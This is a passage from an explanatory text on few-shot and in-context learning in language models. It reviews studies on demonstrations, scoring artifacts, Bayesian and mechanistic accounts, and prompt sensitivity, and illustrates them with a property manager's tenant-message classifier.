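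*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, preprint, July 2026) shows how much the pattern can vary between models. Dwivedi and Soni gave five models the same 200 AG News articles, with between zero and eight demonstrations. They named the four categories in the prompt and asked for only the category name.

They measured performance with macro-averaged F1, counting each answer as either right or wrong. For each category, precision *P* is the share of the articles the model assigned to that category that belong there, and recall *R* is the share of the category's articles that the model assigned to it. The category's F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and the final score is the average F1 over the four categories.

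| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

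Llama 3.1 8B did much better with one example but lost nearly all of that gain with eight. The two largest Llama models did best with no examples. The gains for Gemini and GPT-4o mini were small enough that they could be due to chance, and Dwivedi and Soni estimate that confirming an improvement of 0.04 would take at least 700 articles.

The study used one fixed set of demonstrations, so a strange result may come from those particular examples rather than their number. This may well explain Llama 3.1 8B's collapse with eight examples. Krishna Kumar tested the instruction-tuned version of the same model on AG News too, with five different random draws of examples, and its accuracy rose from 76.0% with none to 84.2% with one and 85.6% with eight. (His figures leave out answers that matched no label, which could hide some failures.) Dwivedi and Soni suggest that the longer prompt exceeded what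 the model could handle, but eight short news items are a tiny fraction of the text Llama 3.1 can process.

Another possible reason that one to three examples hurt the larger Llama models is that so few examples can't cover all four categories. The examples then show fewer labels than the instruction does, and may draw answers towards the categories they include. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.3 70B still scored well below its zero-shot score with eight examples.

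Dwivedi and Soni tested one dataset and no frontier models, so their results are a poor basis for a general rule about how many examples to use. They do show that adding examples without checking the results is risky. The property manager could label a few hundred past messages and compare the same prompt with no examples, one per label and several per label. Repeating the comparison with different examples would be sensible, since the choice and order of examples can both affect the results.

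### When software misreads the answers

The table shows corrected scores for Llama 3.3 70B. Dwivedi and Soni's original parser, the program that extracts the category from a model's answer, failed on many of this model's outputs. With five demonstrations, it found no category in 76% of the answers, and the F1 score was 0.256. With the same model and prompt, a new parser reduced the failures to 2% and raised the score to 0.785.

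Something evidently went wrong with the original scores, but the published explanation doesn't account for it. Dwivedi and Soni say that the model wrapped its answer in an explanation, which the old parser couldn't handle, and give an example that ends with "I would classify this as: World". But the code they print for that parser searches for a category name anywhere in the answer, so it would have found "World". The example also seems too long for the experiment, which cut off every answer after 20 tokens. The paper gives before-and-after figures for this model only.

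A parsing error can also make demonstrations look more useful than they are. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* describes a case in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The prompt told models to put the final answer in a box command, but common evaluation software took the last number in the output instead, so it often marked correct zero-shot answers wrong. Worked examples improved the scores, mostly because they led models to end with a number the software could read. Once the researchers fixed the software, zero-shot prompting did better than the few-shot prompts.

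They also replaced parts of the examples with "xxx". Under the old scoring, examples without their questions or reasoning still helped a little if they kept the phrase "So the answer is". When that phrase was replaced too, accuracy fell back to the uncorrected zero-shot level. A demonstration can therefore be useful in a real application just by making the output readable to another program, as in the tenant prompt, even if it doesn't improve the model's judgement.

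### Worked examples for reasoning models

Examples for mathematics problems usually show the reasoning as well as the answer. After correcting the scoring, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* still found significant gains from such examples for older models such as Llama 2 7B and for the very small Llama 3.2 1B. Some strong models gained little or nothing. The largest of these, Qwen2.5 72B, did about as well when the researchers replaced half the tokens in its examples with "XXX", which suggests that the examples' content had little influence on it.

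Worked examples can make reasoning models perform worse. These models learn to write out long reasoning before they answer, often through reinforcement learning that rewards correct results. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five open models with up to 32 billion weights, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. For each test question, software found the most similar problems in a collection of 114,000 solved ones and put them in the prompt, along with high-quality reasoning written by the larger DeepSeek-R1.

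Accuracy fell for all five models. On AIME 2025, a set of difficult competition problems, one example reduced it by roughly 6% to 16%, and three reduced it by as much as 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell less, by 1% to 5% with one example and 4% to 8% with three. The DeepSeek models had been trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, so unfamiliar reasoning can't explain their declines.

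Wang and colleagues report that a model may copy steps from an example that looks similar but needs a different solution, or may fail to adapt a useful method to the new question. One of their test questions is about choosing chairs in a row so that no chosen chair has chosen chairs on both sides. The worked example lists pairs of neighbours that can't go together. The same method would work for the chairs if the model listed forbidden groups of three. Instead, the model applied a much stricter rule, that no two neighbouring chairs could be chosen.

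Their illustration of copying is less convincing. The question is about arranging the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22, and the model concludes that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a worked example that splits the digits into two groups with sums of about 18. But the conclusion is correct if each digit appears once, because the eight digits add up to 36 and the number can be divisible by 11 only if the two sums are equal. The model may have reached this conclusion by copying, but the conclusion was not the mistake.

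In their remedy, Insight-to-Solve, the model first compares the example's question with the new one, then writes down which parts of the example's method should carry over. It solves the new question using only those notes, not the example itself. An extended version then has the model criticise and revise its reasoning over several rounds. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025, with majority voting for comparison. In majority voting, the model answers the question 32 times without examples, and the most common answer is taken as final.

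| Model | No examples (%) | Insight-to-Solve (%) | With revision (%) | Majority of 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |

On AIME, the extended method was clearly better than a single attempt without examples, but voting was slightly better than both for all three models. According to Wang and colleagues, the extended method and voting process the question a roughly comparable number of times. Much of the improvement on AIME may therefore come from the extra computation, with the worked examples adding little. On GPQA, however, the extended method beat voting for two of the three models.

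Examples can also reduce accuracy on problems that are easy for people. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the commentary for a short football shoot-out and asked who had won. Some versions had strange rules, such as a point for every miss, but the task only required counting. Adding three solved examples reduced average accuracy from 94.6% to 81.8%. The drop was nearly as large with ordinary football rules, so the strange rules weren't the main reason.

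The comparison was not quite fair, because the few-shot questions came from the half that models had found hardest in the zero-shot test. This can explain only part of the difference, since accuracy on that half would have been about 89% even if it had contained all of the zero-shot errors. DeepSeek-R1 is stronger evidence, because it had answered every zero-shot question correctly but scored between 88% and 98% with examples, depending on the rules. Albright and colleagues don't know why accuracy was lower with examples, but suggest that the models may have been unfamiliar with the prompt's question-and-answer layout.

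None of these experiments tested a reasoning model on a task like sorting tenants' messages. But they give the manager a reason to start without worked reasoning and add it only if it improves results on real messages.

### Dozens or hundreds of examples

Later models accept far more text than GPT-3 did, and researchers have tried many-shot prompting, which puts hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt.

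Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, compared few-shot prompting with fine-tuning on 23 tasks from Big-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that were difficult for language models in 2022. For most tasks they had 150 examples to use and another 100 for testing. They also tried combining the two methods by fine-tuning a model on prompts that contained demonstrations and keeping the demonstrations in the prompt afterwards.

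| Model and method | Accuracy with 30 examples available (%) | With about 150 available (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, prompting | 37.2 | 37.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuning | 27.3 | 50.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, both | 55.3 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B, prompting | 64.6 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B, fine-tuning | 62.6 | 72.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, both | 72.3 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompting | 72.8 | 76.6 |

The prompting figures for Gemma use whichever number of examples worked best, up to 100. Allowing more examples made almost no difference to these models, but Gemini 1.5 Pro, a more capable model with a much larger context window, gained nearly four points. On a separate group of 11 language tasks, Gemma's results often improved up to 10 or 20 examples and then levelled off.

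More examples may help most when a model couldn't have guessed the mapping. Bornschein and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro strings of 20 zeros and ones, and the model had to mark every position Even or Odd according to the parity of the digits. Ordinary text provides little help with this task, and most of the information comes from the labels in the examples. The model did better with more examples, but even with 100 it got only about 20% of the strings completely right.

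Long prompts also cost more to run. If each demonstration takes 30 tokens, 150 of them add 4,500 tokens to the prompt for every message the software sorts. Fine-tuning costs money up front, but the prompt can then be short. With 150 sorted messages and a small model that allows fine-tuning, the manager would probably do better to fine-tune it and keep a few demonstrations in the prompt.

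## How a prompt shifts probabilities without changing the model

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the model must pick up the task from the text during its computation. Some researchers have tried to predict how the output changes as a prompt includes more examples. Others have looked for the parts of the network that produce the change.

### Inferring a hidden task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the documents in a model's training data. Wikipedia biographies, for example, often go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to adjust to the kind of document it is continuing. One of the paper's prompts contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". The prompt goes from name to nationality as a biography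 does, even though it isn't one, and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

On this account, a model acts as if it inferred a hidden task from the prompt and then averaged over the tasks that are still possible:

$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid c, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid c)$$

Here *c* is the prompt, *y* is an answer and *θ* is one possible task. Each task gives the answer a probability, and the average weights each task by its probability given the prompt, *p*(*θ* | *c*), called its posterior probability. A task's prior probability is the one it had after training but before the prompt. A new prompt changes the posterior probabilities, and so the probability of the answer.

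Suppose only two tasks are possible in the tenant prompt: sorting messages by danger (the danger rule), which the property manager wants, and sorting them by how worried the tenant sounds (the tone rule). The prior odds of the danger rule to the tone rule are 1 to 9. The manager then adds polite messages about dangerous problems, each labeled URGENT. The danger rule gives that label a probability of 0.9 and the tone rule gives it 0.3, so each example is three times as likely under the danger rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this likelihood ratio once per example, so after *n* examples they are 3ⁿ to 9.

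| Examples | Odds for the danger rule | Probability of the danger rule | Probability of URGENT for a similar new message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 729 to 1 | 0.9986 | 0.90 |

These numbers are illustrative, and a real model would have far more than two possible tasks. Each example moves the probability of the danger rule closer to 1, but it never reaches 1 because the odds stay finite. The probability of URGENT levels off at 0.9, its probability under the danger rule, because more examples can make the task clearer but can't make a difficult message easier to judge.

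An example is useful only if the competing tasks would give it different labels. Both rules would probably label the spare key ROUTINE, so that example has a likelihood ratio of about 1. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?", where the rule could be to name the capital or the largest city. Adding Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul would show that the rule isn't to name the capital.

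Another test of the idea used a task that pairs countries with sports. Some sets of examples used distinctive national sports that pointed to one rule, and others used sports that fitted several rules. With eight examples, Qwen3-235B was right 60% of the time with the distinctive sports and 20% with the ambiguous ones.

### What the theory assumes

Xie and colleagues proved that, as the number of examples grows without limit, the model's most probable answer becomes the best one for the prompt's task, provided each example carries enough information about the task to outweigh the oddness of the prompt. For instance, ordinary text seldom goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". If some tasks are too similar to tell apart, the expected error still falls as the examples get longer, so the inputs are informative as well as the labels. This fits the experiments in which random labels did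 little damage.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. The training documents must come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple random processes in which each token depends on an unseen state. The language model must match the training distribution exactly, which Jiao and colleagues point out is difficult to verify. The prompt's task must also be among those that produced the training documents.

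Xie and colleagues also trained small models on artificial documents of this kind. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. Larger models were more accurate even when they predicted the training data no better than smaller ones. The theory can't explain this because it covers only the training distribution.

A more direct problem is that real models often give different probabilities when the same examples change order. In the tenant calculation, multiplying the odds by 3 gives the same result whichever example comes first, so these models can't be doing an exact Bayesian calculation.

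Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept this but argue that the calculation may still be close. They gave Qwen2.5 models random sequences of zeros and ones and compared the models' predictions for the next digit with the Bayesian ones. Before scoring, they mixed a 1% share of uniform guessing into the models' predictions. They measured prediction loss in bits, where predicting a fair coin toss has a loss of one bit. After 256 digits, the loss per prediction was 0.020 bits above the Bayesian level for the model with 7 billion weights and 0.011 bits above it for the one with 14 billion. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to those from a simple count of past digits, especially for short sequences.

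The match was looser on a harder task. After 100 pairs of numbers with a noisy linear relationship, the 7-billion-parameter model's gap was 0.131 bits. Tenants' messages are much harder to model than either task, and nobody can write down the correct Bayesian answer for them.

It is also unclear what counts as a task. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that definitions vary and that any hidden information that helps in-context learning can qualify. With a definition this loose, the theory can fit almost any result after the fact, so a fair test needs numerical predictions.

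### Predicting behaviour from the number of examples

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the Bayesian account into a formula for one behaviour and its opposite:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = a m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the answer matching the behaviour. *N* is the number of examples and *m* is the strength of activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal states. The researchers estimate the other four values from data. The constant *b* represents the prior odds, *γ* the evidence from each example, and *a* the effect of steering. *α*, in the exponent, makes later examples count for less.

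The formula describes the tenant calculation for the danger rule when there is no steering, *α* = 0, *b* = −log 9 and *γ* = log 3. If *α* were 0.5, the evidence would grow with the square root of the number of examples, so the manager would need 16 examples instead of four to reach a probability of 0.9, and 64 instead of eight to reach 0.9986.

The formula also gives the number of examples at which the behaviour becomes more likely than its opposite:

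$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In the tenant calculation this is two examples, or four if *α* is 0.5. Steering towards the behaviour lowers the number, and steering away raises it.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each question asked whether the model would say a given statement. Up to 128 examples showed how a persona would answer, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. Steering pushed the model towards or away from the same persona. The researchers estimated the four values from the average probabilities at some steering strengths and predicted the averages at others. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual behaviour, and the predicted crossover points had one of 0.97 with the real ones. A sentiment task with permuted labels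 gave similar results.

This fit is very good, but the test was easy. The researchers chose personas that the model would adopt fully within 128 examples, and the new cases differed from the old ones only in steering strength. The formula also fails when steering is very strong, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. Even a perfect fit would show only that the average behaviour follows this curve. The network might produce that behaviour without computing anything like a prior or a likelihood.

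### Recognising a task or learning a new one

In the theory of Xie and colleagues, the examples only help select a task that was already present in training. This is task recognition. In task learning, the examples teach a model a mapping that it didn't have before. (Pan, Gao and colleagues used both terms in the title of a 2023 paper.)

Strictly, the Bayesian account rules out task learning, because a task with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the likelihood ratio and however many examples the prompt contains. Tong and colleagues suggest that a model can still carry out a new task if someone breaks the task into familiar steps. The night porter rule, for example, could be split into asking whether the tenant is locked out and whether the building has a porter with spare keys. Each step adds a chance of error, so a long plan or one badly chosen step can make the result worse.

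In practice, learning a new task is hard to separate from recognising a familiar one. When a model adopts flipped labels, it may have learned a new mapping, or it may have recognised "swap the usual labels" as a familiar task. If "familiar task" is defined broadly enough, almost any learning can count as recognition.

In a system simpler than a language model, the amount of training data affected whether predictions followed new examples or the problems seen in training. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a kernel method, a statistical learner that is much easier to analyse than a neural network. After training on a fixed set of linear problems, the method received examples from a new one. With a moderate amount of training data, it nearly recovered the new problem. With more data, its predictions moved towards the nearest training problem, because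 choosing one of the training problems is the best strategy for the training objective. A language model's training is far more varied, so this effect may be weaker or absent there.

#### Predicting without recovering the rule

A model can also learn enough from examples to make fairly good predictions without being able to state the underlying rule. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) uses 48 invented rules about items with seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high. Each rule used at most four of the attributes and required all of its conditions to hold (AND), at least one (OR), or a minimum number. The prompts contained 100 or 200 labeled examples, enough to leave only one possible rule.

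Four models with 24 to 72 billion weights then predicted labels for new items and stated the rule, which the researchers applied to the same items. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Type of rule | Accuracy of direct predictions (%) | Accuracy of the stated rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 72–83 | 52–63 |
| At least one condition | 69–80 | 50–51 |
| A minimum number of conditions | 67–73 | 51–53 |

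The models never identified exactly the right set of attributes. On average they listed about seven, which was nearly every attribute available. Their direct predictions may have relied on similarity to the examples, or on some part of the rule that they couldn't state.

The next prompts named the attributes that mattered. This helped considerably with AND rules, of which models recovered between 19% and 84%, but not at all with the other types. When the prompts also included the correct levels, recovery rose to between 81% and 100% for AND and OR rules. This rise is less impressive because the models had already been given the rule type, so the prompt now contained the complete answer. Adding one wrong level to each attribute reduced recovery in 11 of 12 comparisons. The models seem to have copied the hints without checking them against the examples.

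Extra training closed the gap for a model with 7 billion weights. After training to both state rules and predict labels, it recovered 97% of new rules and predicted 98% of labels correctly. A version trained only to state rules stated them nearly as well, but its direct predictions fell to the level of guessing. The two skills can evidently develop separately, so the sorting rule a model describes to the property manager may not be the rule behind its labels.

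#### Instructions unlike anything in training

A prompt can describe a familiar task in unfamiliar words. Tong and colleagues give the example of "revert", which means "reply" in Indian English but usually means "undo" in text about code. They call an instruction unsupported if training never paired it with the intended task.

Under certain conditions, they prove that examples can overcome an unsupported instruction. The gap between the model's probability for an answer and the correct one is then at most

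$$C e^{-kN} + \varepsilon$$

where *N* is the number of examples, *k* depends on how well each example separates the task from its closest rival, and *C* includes the effect of the instruction. If the same odd instruction applies throughout, its effect stays fixed while the evidence from the examples grows. If every example has a different odd instruction, the misleading effects can pile up along with the evidence. The last term, *ε*, is the difference between the real model and an ideal Bayesian one. The proof doesn't show that this difference is small, and it relies on an assumption about how the ideal model would treat instructions it had never met.

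One experiment gave Qwen3-235B addition problems written with the wrong sign. Every example gave the sum as its answer, but the sign was always × in one version and randomly ×, / or − in another. The researchers added up to 50 examples and measured how much each one changed the probability of the correct digits. The changes were large at first and then faded when the sign was always ×, but they were still erratic near the end when the sign was random.

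The result matches the theory, but it comes from a single addition problem, and a probability that has stopped changing isn't necessarily high. Still, it suggests that the manager can use an odd label name, such as CODE_7 for urgent messages, if every example uses it the same way.

### Inside the network

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built around attention. An attention head computes a weighted average of the information stored at each token so far, and how much each token counts depends on the text. Adding demonstrations to the prompt therefore changes the head's output, although its learned parameters stay the same.

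#### Induction heads

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If the text contains "A B" and later "A", the head makes "B" more likely. In the tenant prompt, such a head could help reproduce the JSON, because the word "label" follows the opening of every answer. It would be less useful for judging a new message that doesn't repeat an old one.

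According to *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), Olsson and colleagues linked induction heads to the appearance of in-context learning during training. Yin and Steinhardt later disputed the importance of induction heads, finding that few-shot prompting depended mainly on another group of heads, called function vector heads, whose location varied with the task.

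#### Task vectors and function vectors

If a network condenses the examples into a summary of the task, researchers should be able to copy that summary into a run without examples. Xiong and colleagues describe two well-known attempts to do this. Hendel and colleagues took the model's internal state at the separator that follows the examples and called it a task vector. Todd and colleagues combined the outputs of the attention heads that most affected the answer and called the result a function vector.

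*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) provides a closer link to the Bayesian account. Its transformers learned to continue sequences from a fixed set of random processes, 64 in one case. During training, the task vectors for different processes became easier to tell apart. The vectors came to represent the posterior probability of each process, which also appears in Xie and colleagues' formula. But these networks were trained on artificial data with a known list of tasks, which a chat model's training data doesn't have.

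#### Task operators

Xiong and colleagues argue that a fixed vector is too simple for many tasks. Their alternative starts from an exact description of what demonstrations do to one attention head. Let *w* be the share of attention that goes to tokens outside the demonstrations. The head's output **u** is then

$$\mathbf{u} = w\,\mathbf{u}' + \mathbf{b}$$

where **u**′ is the average over the tokens outside the demonstrations, and **b** is what the demonstrations contribute. If they receive 30% of the attention, the head scales the rest of its output by 0.7 and adds **b**.

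This equation follows from splitting a weighted average into two parts, so it would hold even if the model learned nothing from the demonstrations. It doesn't show whether *w* and **b** stay similar from one input to the next. To test that, the researchers recorded both for every head with eight demonstrations in the prompt and averaged them over 32 inputs. They then applied the averages, which they call a task operator, to prompts without demonstrations.

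The experiments tested four models with 3 to 8 billion weights on eight tasks. These are some of the results for Qwen3 8B, as percentages of correct answers.

| Task | No examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.0 | 49.2 | 36.7 | 67.2 | 68.8 |
| Uppercase | 0.0 | 94.5 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse | 0.0 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
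| Deduplicate | 0.0 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K | 58.8 | 73.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 90.8 |

The task vector worked well for changing text to capitals but poorly for reversing a sequence. Tests on Llama 3.1 8B suggest that this depends on where the important changes occur. For capitals, most were at the fixed words of the prompt's template. For reversal, they were spread across the template and the input, and for removing duplicates they were mostly in the output. A vector from one position would miss many of these changes. In Qwen3 4B, using only the scaling or only the added part at the template positions gave zero accuracy on translation.

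The task operator recovered most of the benefit of the examples in this table, but only about 60% of it on GSM8K. It gave little or no benefit where ordinary examples didn't help, as on some of the reasoning tasks for the Llama models. This supports the operator as an explanation, because a general improvement would have raised those scores too.

#### The comparison with gradient descent

Gradient descent, the usual method for training a network, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on some examples. Xiong and colleagues report that Dai and colleagues connected attention to this process in 2023 and described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

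The connection is easiest to see in a small linear model that predicts *Wx* for an input *x*. After one step of gradient descent on examples (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), with a step size of *η*, its prediction for a new input becomes

$$W x + \eta \sum_i (y_i - W x_i)(x_i \cdot x)$$

The sum counts an example's error more heavily when its input is similar to the new one. An attention head also adds up information from earlier tokens, in proportions that depend on a kind of similarity. So one attention layer could change the output in the same way as a small weight update, while the stored weights stay the same.

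Jiao and colleagues criticise much of the theory behind this comparison. To prove their results, researchers often remove the softmax from attention or study very shallow transformers. They also tend to train on data designed to teach in-context learning, such as long series of regression problems, whereas a language model's training text has no such structure. Other papers prove that a transformer could carry out this sort of procedure, but not that a trained language model does. Reordering the examples also leaves the sum in the simple formula unchanged, a weakness it shares with the Bayesian account.

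### What this says about one answer

Suppose the manager fits the formula of Bigelow and colleagues to 1,000 past messages, and it correctly predicts an average probability of 0.9 for the right label. Every message might have a probability of 0.9, in which case running a message again would usually correct a mistake. Or 900 messages might have a probability close to 1 and the other 100 a probability close to 0. Those 100, which might all be polite messages about gas, would then go wrong nearly every time. The formula's prediction is the same in both cases, and Bigelow and colleagues say that it fits averages better than the raw data.

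Studying the network's internals doesn't solve this yet. A task operator is also an average over inputs, and computing one requires the model's internal states, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory of language models as "disproportionately nascent" compared with their practical success.

The theories are more useful for deciding what to try next. They suggest that adding a polite message about a gas leak as an example will improve the tenant prompt more than adding a fourth request for a spare key, and that the tenth similar example will probably help less than the second. For a particular message, the best guide is the probability the model gives each label, if the provider exposes it. If URGENT has a probability of 0.84, plain sampling will return it in about 84 of 100 runs, but the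 theories can't predict which label the next run will return.

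## How results change with wording, order and repetition

Suppose the property manager tests the tenant prompt on 100 past messages, and the model labels 90 of them correctly. That score could change for three separate reasons:

- Wording: the manager rewrites the prompt or changes its layout without changing what it means.
- Order: the manager keeps the same demonstrations but puts them in a different order.
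- Repetition: the manager changes nothing and runs the test again.

The average can be high even when results vary a lot with wording, order and repetition. In these invented results, the manager runs five tests of each kind on the same 100 messages.

| What differs between the tests | Correct labels in each test | Average | Messages with the same label in all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 96, 95, 94, 93, 72 | 90 | 70 |
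| Order | 98, 97, 91, 86, 78 | 90 | 74 |
| Repetition | 91, 90, 90, 90, 89 | 90 | 84 |

A colleague who tidies up the wording could end up with the version that scores 72. Repeating the test barely changes the score, even though 16 messages get different labels in different runs, because each run has about as many new mistakes as corrected ones.

### Early experiments on order and format

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, put four labeled film reviews in a prompt and tried all 24 possible orders with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy, while others gave about 50%, no better than guessing between two labels. With most of the bad orders, the model chose one label far too often. Contextual calibration, which corrects for a model's bias toward certain labels, raised accuracy but left much of the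 variation between orders.

A good order for one model could be a bad one for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next largest. Larger models were less sensitive to order on some tasks. For the largest GPT-3 model, the standard deviation of accuracy across orders (a measure of typical distance from the average) was only 0.6 points on the film reviews, but 7.3 points on a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones. *Order Matters* (2025) separated the effect of order from the effect of which examples were chosen, and found that order still mattered and that universally good orders were hard to identify.

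Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the examples and their order fixed and changed only the format. They varied details such as capital letters, spaces, colons and the numbering of options in 53 tasks. With ten random formats for each task, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points for the Llama 2 and Falcon models. The largest gap they highlight was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. In one four-label task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

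A spread can only grow as researchers try more formats. In a search through 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. A compressed version of Llama 2 70B had a median of 17 and a maximum of 88. Each maximum comes from the worst of 53 tasks, so the medians are a better guide to what a typical user would have seen.

### Wrong answers or rigid scoring

Some of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They compared traditional scoring methods, which rank the answer options by probability or extract an answer from the text with fixed rules, with scoring by another language model. They gave that model the question, the correct answer and the response, and asked whether the response matched the correct answer.

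The difference was very large for Gemma 2 9B on ARC Challenge, the set of school science questions. When the researchers ranked the options by probability, the model's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a judge model, it was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, but 12 scores with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so the range was probably 1.7.) On a mathematics benchmark, where the traditional scoring could already recognise equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similarly stable results.

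Judge models are also sensitive to wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini preferred the same response under two equivalent judging prompts on only seven of ten questions. But it had to choose the better of two responses, which is harder than checking a response against a known answer. Hua and colleagues also got almost the same results with a second judge model, and human annotators largely agreed with their first judge.

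The human annotations are also the best evidence that some sensitivity is real. People checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 73% of the questions, so correctness depended on the template for more than a quarter of them. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, only 52% of questions had consistent results. The results fit with stable averages, and Hua and colleagues present them as high agreement.

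Rigid scoring also matches how some applications handle a model's output. A judge would accept a correct label in the wrong format, but the forwarding program can't use it. A researcher who wants to know what a model can work out should use tolerant scoring, while the manager should score the output with the application's own parser.

### Sensitivity in newer models

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested six open models and two commercial models from 2025 in *Brittlebench*. They changed the text of existing multiple-choice questions in ways that kept the correct answer the same, and checked samples to confirm this. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with the worst change of each type, averaged over six benchmarks.

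| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing did little harm to most of the models, which supports Hua and colleagues, but the result for GPT-5 does not support them, although more reasoning might have helped it. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, so they may have been clearer than a person's rewording. Each figure comes from the worst change in its group, so chance alone would make some of the figures positive.

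Word-level changes did more damage, and the manager can't prevent them. The manager controls the wording of the prompt, but tenants will keep sending messages with typos.

Romanou and colleagues also measured how often individual questions went from right to wrong. Let *q*ᵢ be the share of versions of question *i* that a model answers correctly. The total variance in correctness then has two parts:

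$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_i(q_i) + \operatorname{E}_i\left[q_i(1-q_i)\right]$$

Here *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E is the average over questions. The first part is large when some questions are always easy and others always hard. The second is large when the model gets the same question right under some wordings and wrong under others. At 90% accuracy, the second part is zero if the same tenth of questions fail under every wording, and the first part is zero if every question fails under one wording in ten.

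The second part made up about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. But Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so these shares are upper limits on the effect of the changes, because they include any differences that repeating the same prompt would have produced.

Other recent results are mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 questions about priorities, such as whether to attend first to a watercolor in the rain or to a dog in a waterproof coat, and found no statistically reliable shift in the average choices of four models. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analyzed 132,000 prompt variations and found that prompts with higher average scores were also more stable. This may be partly because scores close to 100% have little room to vary.

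The large spreads of 2021 and 2023 are therefore a poor guide to how much current models' average scores vary. Individual answers vary more, especially on hard questions.

### Different answers at temperature zero

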